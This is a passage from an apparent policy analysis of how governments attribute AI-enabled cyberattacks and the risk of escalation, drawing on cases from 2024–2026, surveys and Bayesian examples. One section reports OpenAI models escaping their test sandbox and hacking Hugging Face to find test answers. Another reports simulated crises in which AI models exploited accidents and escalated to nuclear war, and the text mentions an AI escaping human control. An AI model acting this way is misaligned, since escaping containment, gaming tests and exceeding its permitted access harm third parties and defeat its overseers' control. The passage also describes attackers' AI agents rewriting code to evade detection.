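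Four days later, Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind ongoing EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a China-backed group. It also reported that the attack was still going on after a month and that the first confirmed leak of personal data affected users of EU Academy, an online training site. By 6 December, the Commission had not officially made the accusation against the group.

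Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down on 26 November but kept paying pensions and benefits. Besides Burnham's statements to the parliamentary committee, the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the House of Commons that the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. Martin notes that the government did not say which agency had reached that conclusion. It also named no suspect. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences. He also said that AI would top the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027.

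On 25 November, Canada found a breach in the system its foreign ministry uses to issue export permits. It shut the system down and restored it three days later. When ministers announced the wider intrusion on 30 November, they warned that other services might go offline while technicians installed security patches. Carney promised stronger defences and called for international cooperation. ABC News reports that Canada's statement did not link its case to the European or British ones. The attacks came close together and may have involved similar tools, but that does not show that one attacker was responsible.

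The American agencies' warnings described methods but named no state. In November the FBI said that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had been using ARTEX since at least August. On 30 November CISA published an advisory on attacks against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how many federal agencies the hackers had breached. The FBI's notice of 5 December said that the campaigns had been under way since at least October. Skinner points out that the notice announced no arrests or charges.

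Companies were more specific. Greig reports that Microsoft had evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups were using ARTEX, and that Amazon had tied Chinese hackers to the use of a similar tool, Cairn, against several universities in Asia. These findings link groups to tools but don't establish who attacked a given ministry.

### What unnamed officials told the press

The closest thing to an American accusation came on 4 December, the day before the FBI's notice. The *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for several recent intrusions into government systems, including systems used by the CIA and FBI. In *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, Constantin (2026) writes that the newspaper had reported early signs of Chinese involvement in November and that officials had since become more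 confident.

Officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that spy agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Some officials and outside experts thought it likely that such hackers had also reached the Agriculture Department and the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police forces consult. It was unclear how serious the breaches were. Officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

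Later coverage dropped some of these qualifications. The newspaper's first sentence included the words "most likely responsible". Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quoted those words but left them out of its headline, so people who read only the headline could not tell how certain the attribution was. Kreps and Das's respondents had paid little attention to such qualifications even when they read them.

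By the strict definition, this was not a public attribution, because no official put their name to it. The FBI could have adopted the claim in its notice the next day but did not. Even so, the American public now had a suspect. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the news as "a call to action". He wanted the administration to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.

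An opposition leader could have accused the president of weakness towards China but instead complained about weak defences. A government can address that complaint without acting against its rival. Some of this reaction might be expected from research on people exposed to cyberattacks, which found anger at their own governments as well as at the attackers. But one politician's reaction on the first day is thin evidence, and anger may take longer to build.

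### The record in one place

The table lists the incidents by the date the accusation or announcement became public. "Stated as fact" means the accuser gave no level of confidence.

| Date | Operation | Who named a culprit | How sure | What the victim's government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Bot farm on X | US Justice Department: Russia | Stated as fact | Seized two domains |
| December 2024 | Fake news sites during the US election | US Treasury: Moscow centre working for Russian military intelligence | Stated as fact | Sanctions |
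| April 2025 | Asian Winter Games | Harbin police: NSA | Stated as fact; use of AI "most likely" | Wanted list and reward |
| July 2025 | Malicious software in Ukraine | Ukraine's cyber response team: Russian military hackers | Moderate | Technical warning |
| November 2025 | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic: Chinese state-sponsored group | High | No public penalty known |
| December 2025 | German election | Germany: Russia | Stated as fact | Summoned the ambassador; EU sanctions |
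| June 2026 | Fake consulting firms | FBI official: Chinese intelligence | Stated as fact; Justice Department wrote "suspected" | Seized 13 domains |
| August 2026 | Taiwanese agencies | Dream: operators probably connected to China | Likely | Alerts and new guidelines |
| November 2026 | European Commission | Press: Commission suspects China-backed group | Suspicion | Took systems offline |
| November 2026 | British welfare department | Nobody | | Investigation and review |
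| November 2026 | Canadian government | Nobody | | Security patches |
| December 2026 | American agencies | Unnamed officials: China-linked hackers | "Most likely" | Warnings that named no state |

The response to each of the six official accusations was mild and usually came with the accusation or within days of it. The Justice Department announced its seizures, and the Treasury its sanctions, at the same time as their accusations. None of the accusers had publicly threatened a specific punishment beforehand, so none could break its word by doing no more. Germany did promise countermeasures, and the EU sanctions allowed it to keep that promise within three days. Like the eight older cases, these accusations therefore provide little evidence about audience costs. They provide some evidence that naming a state over an AI-enabled operation does not by itself create a public demand that leaders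 can't satisfy.

Governments blamed a state for every influence operation in the table but for none of the five intrusions they disclosed in the second half of 2026, counting the American agencies' breaches as one. This difference is hard to interpret because it could have more than one cause. Governments may be more cautious about blaming a state for an intrusion, which can be more damaging and might make voters angrier. AI tools that anyone can download also make it harder to be sure who broke in.

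But the influence operations also differ from the intrusions in the country involved. Russia was behind all three influence operations, while China, whose trade matters far more to Western governments, is suspected of the intrusions. Relations with Russia were already so bad after it invaded Ukraine that one more accusation carried little risk. No government is known to have officially accused China of an AI-enabled influence operation, and only Ukraine has officially blamed Russia for an AI-enabled intrusion, so it is impossible to tell which difference matters more.

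The attacks may also be too recent for governments to have assigned blame. Governments took months to make accusations over NotPetya and SolarWinds, and Germany waited almost ten months after its election to make its own. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had known about its attack for about six weeks, and Britain for ten days. The FBI did blame North Korea for the Sony attack in under four weeks, so a quick accusation is possible when the evidence is good. Taiwan is the only victim that can't explain its silence by an unfinished investigation, since it announced in August that it knew the source.

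The sample of six cases is very small, and the cases are not independent. The United States made three of the accusations, and two of the others involved the same Moscow centre or the same Russian intelligence service. The list probably leaves out AI-enabled attacks that victims mistook for ordinary ones, especially in 2024 and 2025, when few investigators were looking for AI. Like the older record, it includes no attack that killed anyone. If one of the governments that were attacked in autumn 2026 named China and then broke into Chinese networks in reply, the share of accusations followed by cyber retaliation would rise from none in six to one in seven.

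## How does AI change the risk that blame leads to escalation?

The six official accusations over AI-enabled attacks drew mild responses, but six cases are too few to rule out that AI makes blame more dangerous. AI could make governments less sure whom to blame, add new accusers and give accused states better excuses. It could also cause damage that nobody ordered and leave officials less time to think. Some of these changes may make escalation less likely, since a government that can't tell who attacked it has a good reason to say nothing.

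### Skill as a clue

In September 2026 Google reported, as Anthropic did, that an attacker's skill had become a much weaker sign that a state was behind an intrusion. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a group that used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. According to Otto, the hacker worked alone and targeted European political parties. A government that discovered such an intrusion might well suspect Russia, whose officers broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The criminals got into systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers'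 records, which an intelligence service would also want.

An example with invented numbers shows how much certainty a government could lose. Hackers have broken into its tax office, and the only suspects are a hostile neighbour and criminals. Before looking at the evidence, officials put the probability that the neighbour did it at 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. They then find that the attack was sophisticated. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply the odds by how many times likelier a sophisticated attack would be if the neighbour were guilty than if criminals were.

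Suppose the odds that a state carried out an attack start at 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If 40 per cent of state attacks are sophisticated but only 10 per cent of criminal ones are, state attacks are four times as likely to be sophisticated, so finding that the attack was sophisticated raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If AI tools raise those shares to 60 per cent for states and 50 per cent for criminals, state attacks are only 1.2 times as likely to be sophisticated, and the same finding raises the odds to just 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent.

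An accusation made at 86 per cent certainty will be wrong about one time in seven, and one made at 64 per cent will be wrong more than one time in three. Voters may treat the two alike, because both are above the level of certainty at which Americans in one survey began to support retaliation. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, Iran retaliated only when it was more than 75 per cent sure, so it would retaliate at 86 per cent but not at 64.

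The table also includes a country with no obvious enemy, whose officials start with odds of only 1 to 2 that their main suspect was responsible. The last column adds a second clue, a choice of targets that is three times as likely if the attacker is a state as it is if the attackers are criminals.

| | Before any evidence | Sophisticated attack, before AI tools | Sophisticated attack, with AI tools | With AI tools, plus the choice of targets |
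|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious enemy | 60% | 86% | 64% | 84% |
| No obvious enemy | 33% | 67% | 38% | 64% |

When the skill shown in an attack is weak evidence of who carried it out, a government with an obvious enemy still thinks that enemy is probably guilty, mostly because it thought so to begin with. An attacker hoping to start a quarrel could exploit this. A government without an obvious enemy no longer has a likely culprit unless it finds another clue.

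Less certainty about who was responsible should mean fewer accusations, and so less pressure to escalate after any one attack, but it may also mean more attacks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among four ways deterrence could fail, because attackers hold back only if they think they might get caught. Generous, Cook and Pruet work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and are concerned with threats far more serious than the hacking of a tax office.

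### Clues that remain

Finding that an attacker used AI does not narrow the list of suspects. A clue doesn't change the odds between suspects if all of them are equally likely to leave it, and John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said it was safe to assume that all attackers now use AI in some way (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

The choice of targets is a better clue, and Anthropic used it when it judged that an operator calling himself "JackPoterz" was consistent with Russian state espionage. He spoke Russian, and his methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. He targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, and copied all the development software for a drone's vision system. He also spent days working out how that system was built, which few criminals would do.

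Investigators often link attacks by finding the same malicious code in each, but AI can remove this clue too. The same operator's AI agents checked whether security products recognised his code, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. If many attackers do this, investigators will find fewer matches.

Automated attacks can also be careless. In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe was the first intrusion run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. The AI in this intrusion compared software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked computers whose owners hadn't installed it. Its operators had left the server exposed, with victims' data and hacking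 tools still on it.

These traces showed a lot about the method but little about the sponsor. Google based its attribution to Russian speakers on comments in the code, including a note telling the user where to enter passwords for AI services. The victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, which fits several motives. Google was right not to name a group or state, because a chatbot can write Russian comments for anyone who wants to frame Russia.

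The records of AI companies are a newer source of evidence. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned over the course of a year for hacking-related misuse, and catalogued 13,873 separate actions by their users. Records like these can show what an attacker asked for, in which language, and sometimes how the attacker paid, none of which appears in a victim's own logs.

But the records are available only if the attacker uses an AI company that keeps them and will share them. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign of 2025 only because it ran on Anthropic's platform. It adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack involved new AI capabilities.

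The attackers in Google's case ran some of their models on their own machines, so no company would have a full record of what they did. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find targets and begin attacks. If he used DeepSeek's own service, the records are in China, where a Western investigator would struggle to get them.

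Records can also be misleading. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report attacked other organisations for about three weeks with a stolen access key, so the account belonged to another victim. Records may also be deleted before an attack is discovered. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, Anthropic requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. The SolarWinds hackers made their trial run 14 months before anyone discovered the operation. Queries that old might be gone unless the company had already flagged the account.

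### Accusations by AI companies

Security companies have been naming suspected states for years. An AI company can sometimes do so earlier, because it can see the attacker using its model and may discover an intrusion before the victim does. It could publish an accusation before the victim's government has begun to investigate or decided how to respond.

An early accusation by someone else would make a government's silence more embarrassing, and in the model by Edwards and colleagues, that embarrassment can push the government to make its own accusation. A prime minister who learned from a newspaper that Russian spies had been in her defence ministry would have to comment the same day, and might promise more than she would have after a week's thought.

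There are also reasons to expect less escalation. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, so officials will often have some warning of a company's accusation. They can also say they are still investigating, since the company does not speak for the government. Anthropic's accusation against China in 2025 brought no visible pressure on President Trump. Such accusations are also becoming routine. Google's September report described AI use by groups that it linked to China, Iran and North Korea, under names that most voters would not recognize, such as Basin Castle and Midnight Neptune.

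AI companies have their own stake in relations between Washington and Beijing. Anthropic's September report also accused seven Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of another company's models. American security agencies published a warning about the practice that week. A Chinese spokesman could argue that Anthropic accuses China of hacking because Chinese companies are its competitors. Leal and Musgrave's respondents trusted independent experts more than intelligence agencies, but people may not consider a company in this position independent.

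### Attacks that nobody ordered

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI models acting on their own broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test. OpenAI was testing them on 898 hacking problems, with the safeguards that normally stop them writing attack code turned down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the models escaped from their isolated test environment.

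Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later. On 16 July it announced the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

If the models had broken into a ministry and its government had blamed a rival state on 17 July, the public would have learned four days later that the accusation was false. The truth came out that quickly because the company running the models recognised what they had done and admitted it, whereas a military laboratory whose agent had escaped might say nothing.

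A state's AI agent could also exceed its orders during a deliberate operation, for instance by spreading from a ministry to a hospital. The risk of escalation then depends partly on whether the victim believes the damage was accidental. The accused government can't claim that part of the operation was a mistake without admitting to the operation, which governments hardly ever do. Many analysts doubt that Russia meant NotPetya to spread as far as it did, but Russia denied responsibility, so it could not offer that excuse.

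Public reactions to machine error may also affect the risk of escalation. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied a military drone's autonomy and asked how much blame its operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous, but autonomy made little difference to how reliable they thought the system was.

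The respondents' tendency to blame the operator less may help a government that says its AI agent went too far. But they were judging an operator in their own country's forces, whom they had reason to excuse. Victims of a foreign attack may be less forgiving, and may decide that a government is more to blame for releasing an agent it can't control than for a human error. The result also doesn't show whether people who blame the operator less blame his government more.

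### Accidents in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines how AI models react to accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

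Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and in several cases the models looked for ways to benefit from them rather than just limit the damage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use a similar misunderstanding to secure territory. In another game, Claude's reasoning raised the concern that an accident had exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

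Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars in the games came from accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to full-scale nuclear war. The accidents had this effect because the model's choices were already close to the top of the escalation scale. In the cyber exchanges that governments have had so far, the same error would start from a much lower level.

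These results cover only three AI models, which their makers have since replaced with newer versions. Governments in a crisis can call the other side and consult allies, and their officials fear for their own lives. No government is known to have let a model decide how to respond to a cyberattack. The findings would matter more if ministries began asking such models for advice. A model that treated an accident as an opportunity might discourage a leader from explaining it to the other side.

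The Los Alamos paper considers a more extreme case, an AI system that has escaped human control and pursues its own aims. Such a system might be impossible to deter or threaten. Retaliating against the country where it was built would punish people who could no longer stop it.

### Forged evidence and claims of forgery

Accused governments have always been able to claim that the evidence against them was forged. AI makes this claim easier to believe, because anyone can now produce a convincing fake document or recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit a guilty person gets from this doubt the "liar's dividend".

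In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then of a hypothetical reply. Politicians who falsely claimed misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. AI-generated video has become much more convincing since then, so the video result may no longer hold.

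Most evidence about a cyberattack is written material, such as server logs, code and intelligence summaries, and few people can check it. A claim of forgery should therefore work fairly well, at least on the accused leader's own public. Foreigners may be harder to persuade because they have no loyalty to the leader. In Bloch and McManus's experiments, strong evidence, including satellite images, removed most of a denial's calming effect. If people stop trusting such images, denials may regain that effect even after a well-documented attack.

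In the victim's country, more successful denials would reduce the pressure on a leader to retaliate. They would also protect guilty states and tempt them to attack again. In the accused country, people who think the evidence is fake will believe a foreign government has slandered them, and they may want their own government to respond. That is more dangerous if the charge is false, because both publics would then feel they were the victim.

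### Speed

AI may make attacks so fast and numerous that officials have to respond before they know enough. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that cyber operations have been weak because staff can study only so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many campaigns at once. AI agents could remove these limits, and damage that used to be temporary could last.

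Their argument depends on how quickly attackers do damage and how quickly defenders repair it. If hackers disable ten servers an hour and technicians restore six, the number out of action grows by four an hour and reaches 96 after a day. If the technicians can restore twelve an hour, the same attack is a nuisance. A government in the first situation would find it much harder to accept sanctions as a sufficient response, and might try to stop the attack at its source.

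The attacks of 2026 give this argument limited support. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that hackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But after the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared within days did not work. Hultquist said that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale (Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Canada restored its export permit system in three days, so defenders there were keeping up with the attackers.

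A fast attack calls for a fast defence, but the government can take longer to blame anyone. Technicians can disconnect a ministry's computers in minutes while investigators take months to decide who broke in. Defence and blame are harder to separate in a military crisis, when an attack on radar or communications might be the start of an invasion and waiting could be disastrous.

Several attacks at once can also look like one campaign. If five unrelated groups used the same free hacking tool on five ministries in a week, the public would probably think a single enemy had carried out one much more serious attack. A government that blamed one culprit for all five would then face pressure to respond more harshly than that culprit's actions justified.

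Payne's games also suggest that deadlines increase escalation, at least by AI models. On an escalation scale ending at 1,000 (full nuclear war), GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

### Automated retaliation

A government could respond to the speed of attacks by automating retaliation. This would also be an extreme way of tying hands, because a leader can't back down from a threat that a machine will carry out without her approval.

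In *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested the effects of automated nuclear threats in survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. Threats backed by an automated launch system could be more credible than other nuclear threats, and could make respondents more willing to back down. Payne notes that this advantage comes from reducing human control, which also makes such systems dangerous.

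The AI models in Payne's games were less likely to back down when threatened. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one asked people about a single crisis and the other had models play each other over many turns. But a threat that would make a member of parliament back down might not have the same effect on an AI model.

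Automated retaliation for hacking could hit the wrong target. The Estonian scenario avoided this problem because everyone knows who has invaded a country. Suppose a system retaliates whenever its software is at least 60 per cent sure of the culprit. If it acted on 100 attacks at the 64 per cent certainty in the earlier example, it would hit the wrong target about 36 times. A hostile third state could also deliberately trigger retaliation by imitating a rival.

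Automation would also remove the pauses in which leaders have changed their minds, as Trump did when he called off air strikes on Iran in 2019. A system designed to make his threats credible would have had to ignore the cancellation. Automated defences that only block traffic or disconnect computers carry much less risk, because a mistake mostly harms the country that makes it.

### Testing the effect of AI

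None of the experiments on blame by Kreps and Das, Jardine and colleagues, Hedgecock and Sukin, or Bloch and McManus varied whether AI had carried out the attack, so they can't show whether voters would be angrier about an AI-enabled attack or more willing to excuse it. The studies of drones, political scandals and nuclear threats address related questions, but their respondents did not judge a leader who had blamed a rival for hacking.

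A direct test would vary both whether the government names a rival before doing nothing and whether the attackers were human hackers or AI agents, then compare the prime minister's approval across the four groups.

Suppose that publicly blaming a rival and then holding back lowers a leader's approval by six points when the hackers are human and ten when they are AI agents. AI then adds four points to the loss. If the drop were only three points with AI agents, AI would make restraint easier.

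Respondents should all read the same statement of how sure the government is. Otherwise, those who read about AI may assume that the evidence is weaker, and the researchers would be measuring the effect of that doubt instead of the effect of AI. A separate version could vary whether the accused state denies the attack, calls the evidence fake or says that its agent exceeded its orders. Another could vary whether a company or the government names the rival first.

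The main obstacle is sample size. The researchers would need nearly 19,000 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point difference between the two effects, and about 3,000 to detect a ten-point difference. Most surveys on cyberattacks have had between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents, and a study of that size could miss an effect large enough to matter politically.

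## What can a government do instead of publicly naming a rival?

A government that is sure who attacked it can warn the rival in private, announce the attack without blaming anyone, or name the hackers but not the state behind them. It can also leave the accusation to a company, charge individual hackers, or make the accusation jointly with its allies. With each option, the government gives up something that accusing the rival publicly and alone might achieve, so it first has to decide what it wants to achieve by assigning blame.

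Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, set out the possible aims of public attribution and four conditions that help or hinder a government in pursuing them: its intelligence, the severity of the attack, its relations with the attacker, and what it can do afterwards. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better. One risk they mention is that public blame can entrench hostility between two states and so limit the accuser's options.

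Setting norms is the aim that most needs publicity, because other states can't learn what a government considers unacceptable if it never objects. Spying is a poor case for setting norms, since most states do it. Egloff and Smeets doubt that the Dutch exposure of Russian officers outside the chemical weapons organisation did much for norms, partly because the American NSA had itself broken into United Nations networks. They think it made more sense as a way to disrupt Russian intelligence.

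Publishing the attackers' methods disrupts them more than naming their government does. Researchers at Columbia University studied nine hacking groups whose operations had become public and found that exposure had made the groups pause but had not deterred them. Exposure does less harm to attackers who use tools that anyone can download, because they can easily replace them. That applies to many of the intruders who used ARTEX in 2026.

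Defenders mainly need technical detail, although naming the attacker can help. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that network administrators install a fix sooner when they hear that "a nation-state intelligence service" is exploiting the flaw. A government could tell them this without naming the state.

Publicity matters more for domestic politics and alliances. Exposing a foreign operation can win an intelligence agency public trust and protect its budget, and a joint accusation by several governments shows that they see the same threat. A private warning does neither. It is mainly useful for persuading the rival to stop, since the rival learns either way that it has been caught.

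### Announcing an attack without blaming anyone

In 2015 the United States announced that hackers had stolen records from its Office of Personnel Management. The thefts affected more than 22 million people, and the files included fingerprints, medical and financial histories, and the names of relatives and friends. Officials said privately that the evidence left little doubt that China was responsible, but in July the administration decided not to blame China publicly.

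SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft* gives several reasons the United States did not publicly blame China. Officials were unwilling to reveal how they knew, which probably involved intercepting foreign officials' communications. They regarded the theft as ordinary espionage, unlike the theft of company secrets for which American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers the year before. One security official worried that if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers, China would start indicting NSA staff.

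Other officials feared that a public quarrel would lead foreign spies to collect more intelligence or tighten their own security, according to NDTV. Timing was also a concern. The Daily Beast reported that an accusation in early July would have disrupted the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme, which included China, and that Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September.

American officials considered imposing sanctions on China for some other stated reason and then telling Beijing privately that the theft was part of the cause. This would have punished China without giving the public an accusation to react to, but the sanctions would have been hard to justify to Congress or allies without mentioning the theft.

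Although the administration did not formally blame China, the director of national intelligence had already called it the leading suspect. The security company CrowdStrike had also traced the theft to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, using evidence the US government had given it. Newspapers repeated both claims, yet there was no visible public demand for retaliation that the administration could not resist. This is a useful test of the idea that voters pressure a leader once they know who the attacker is, though a theft of files that killed nobody is less likely to create that pressure than a deadly attack.

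Officials also changed their minds about how quiet to be. The Washington Times (2015) reported on 1 August that the administration had decided to retaliate in some way, and quoted an official who said the government needed to be "a bit more public about our responses" for the sake of deterrence. The administration announced no retaliation, but in February 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, openly listed the theft among China's thefts of Americans' data while announcing charges over a different hack.

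### Naming the hackers but not their country

In July 2025, Singapore publicly named a hacking group without naming a country. Its minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in a speech that UNC3886 was attacking Singapore's critical infrastructure. "I can say that it is serious and it is ongoing," he said, according to BSS's *Singapore facing 'serious' cyberattack, says minister* (2025). Security experts had linked the group to China.

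This was more than Singapore had usually said. In 2018 hackers stole the medical data of about 1.5 million patients of the health provider SingHealth, including the prime minister's. The government argued that naming the culprits would not make the country more secure (Techgoondu, 2025). Asked in 2025 why the policy had changed, Shanmugam replied that Singapore had made earlier incidents public even if it had not named groups (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident*, 2025).

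If the government names only the group, companies can still look up its known methods and check their own networks, and the group's sponsors still learn that Singapore has found them. Since the government has not accused another state, the opposition can't ask why it has failed to punish one. A small country that trades heavily with China also has good reason to avoid a direct accusation.

But anyone could look up which country the group came from. RUSI's *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us* treated the speech as Singapore's first public accusation against a China-linked group, and Digital Watch's *Singapore probes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure linked to UNC3886* reports that China denied any involvement. Singapore therefore got much the same denial that a full accusation would have produced, but it could still say that it had accused nobody in Beijing.

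AI may make this option harder to use. If attackers have AI agents rewrite their code, a government might know that an intruder was foreign and skilled but be unable to match the intruder to any group.

### Leaving the accusation to a company

A government can leave it to a security or AI company to name the attacker, then comment as much or as little as it likes. The Trump administration did not take up Anthropic's accusation against China in 2025, and suffered no visible harm. In the personnel records case, the government gave CrowdStrike the evidence and let it draw the conclusion. A government that shares evidence openly gets some of the benefit of an accusation, but if it does so secretly and is found out, the company will look like its mouthpiece.

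Hacked companies have their own reasons not to name the attacker. Brett Callow, a consultant who advises such companies, told a cybersecurity conference in 2026 that attribution is "extremely risky" because the accused may respond (Channel Dive, 2026). A government might retaliate diplomatically, and a criminal gang might publish the stolen data. Many cyber insurance policies exclude acts of war, so a company that blames a foreign state may lose its payout. The lawyer Mike Egan said that some of his clients wrongly expected an accusation to excuse them for being hacked. Instead, their customers became more worried about what a foreign government would do with their data.

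Security companies don't face the insurance problem, and they gain publicity from naming attackers. If a government leaves this to companies, most accusations will therefore come from firms with a commercial interest in making them, and the government can't control the timing.

### Charging individual hackers

An indictment counts as a public attribution if it identifies the accused as working for a state, as the American charges against five Chinese officers did in 2014. Prosecutors can also leave the state out. In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese company, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. They did not allege that the Chinese government had directed the employees, although researchers had tied the company to China's security ministry.

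An indictment is credible because prosecutors expect to have to prove it in court. It also limits the punishment to a few people, which gives a leader something to show voters without committing her to act against the rival state. But the accused seldom come to trial, because they can avoid countries that would extradite them. For this reason, Segal and Laskai recommend in *A New Old Threat* sanctions on the companies that profit from stolen secrets.

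Indictments can damage quieter diplomacy. After the 2014 charges, China suspended a cyber working group that the two governments had set up the year before. Egloff and Smeets still see the charges as useful leverage, because they made cybersecurity a higher priority for the two presidents. They add that a government hoping for a trial should be careful about declaring the suspects guilty first.

### Sharing the accusation with allies

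Joint attribution is still public naming, but it spreads the risk of retaliation, which matters most to smaller countries. The Dutch used the six months after catching the Russian officers partly to win support from others. When the Dutch went public in October 2018, American prosecutors charged seven Russian officers that day, and by the next day seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some form.

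Allies can make it easier or harder for a leader to back down. If she wants to hold back, she can tell voters that they preferred sanctions, which is a better excuse than saying she changed her mind. But if she has persuaded them to take a risk, she will find it harder to withdraw the accusation later. Joint statements also take time, and governments that disagree about a rival tend to settle on mild wording.

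In November 2026, France accused Iran of a cyberattack that had defrosted refrigerators at about 700 shops, spoiling food and starting equipment fires. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that Paris summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would press for EU sanctions. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the attack the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. Shops in many towns had lost their stock, so the government could hardly have stayed silent about the attack itself.

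### Why leaders go private

Leaders often avoid making threats in public, even though audience cost theory suggests they should make them where backing down would hurt them. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, offers two reasons. Publicity increases the political damage from failure more than it increases the reward for success, and a leader can't fully predict how the public will react once she has its attention. If voters turn out to dislike the policy, the rival may conclude that she is less likely to carry out the threat.

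Baum tested this on American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994. When national security interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary unless they were confident of winning a fight. Most hacking fits that description, because the stakes are usually modest and no president can be confident of making another state's hackers stop. But the study covers military crises before the spread of the internet, and governments have since accused rivals of many intrusions.

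Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) explains why a private threat can still work. A public threat makes it harder for the leader who issues it to back down, but it also makes giving way more humiliating for the rival. A private threat is less convincing, but the rival can give way without his own public or colleagues knowing, which can make up for that weakness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival leader would lose 2 by ending a hacking operation, because his spies would learn less, and 4 if he were sanctioned for continuing it. If his accuser publicly demands that he stop, he would lose another 5 at home by giving way. Stopping would then lose him 7 in total, so he accepts the sanctions. If the accuser makes the demand in private, he would lose only 2 by stopping. He may suspect a bluff, but he will stop as long as he thinks sanctions are more likely than not.

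A private threat is less advantageous when the demand is to stop hacking than when it is something visible, such as withdrawing troops, because a leader who denies a hacking operation can end it unnoticed even after a public accusation. The accuser may lose little credibility by keeping a threat private, since Takei's respondents found public threats only slightly more convincing than private ones.

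### The talks before the 2015 agreement

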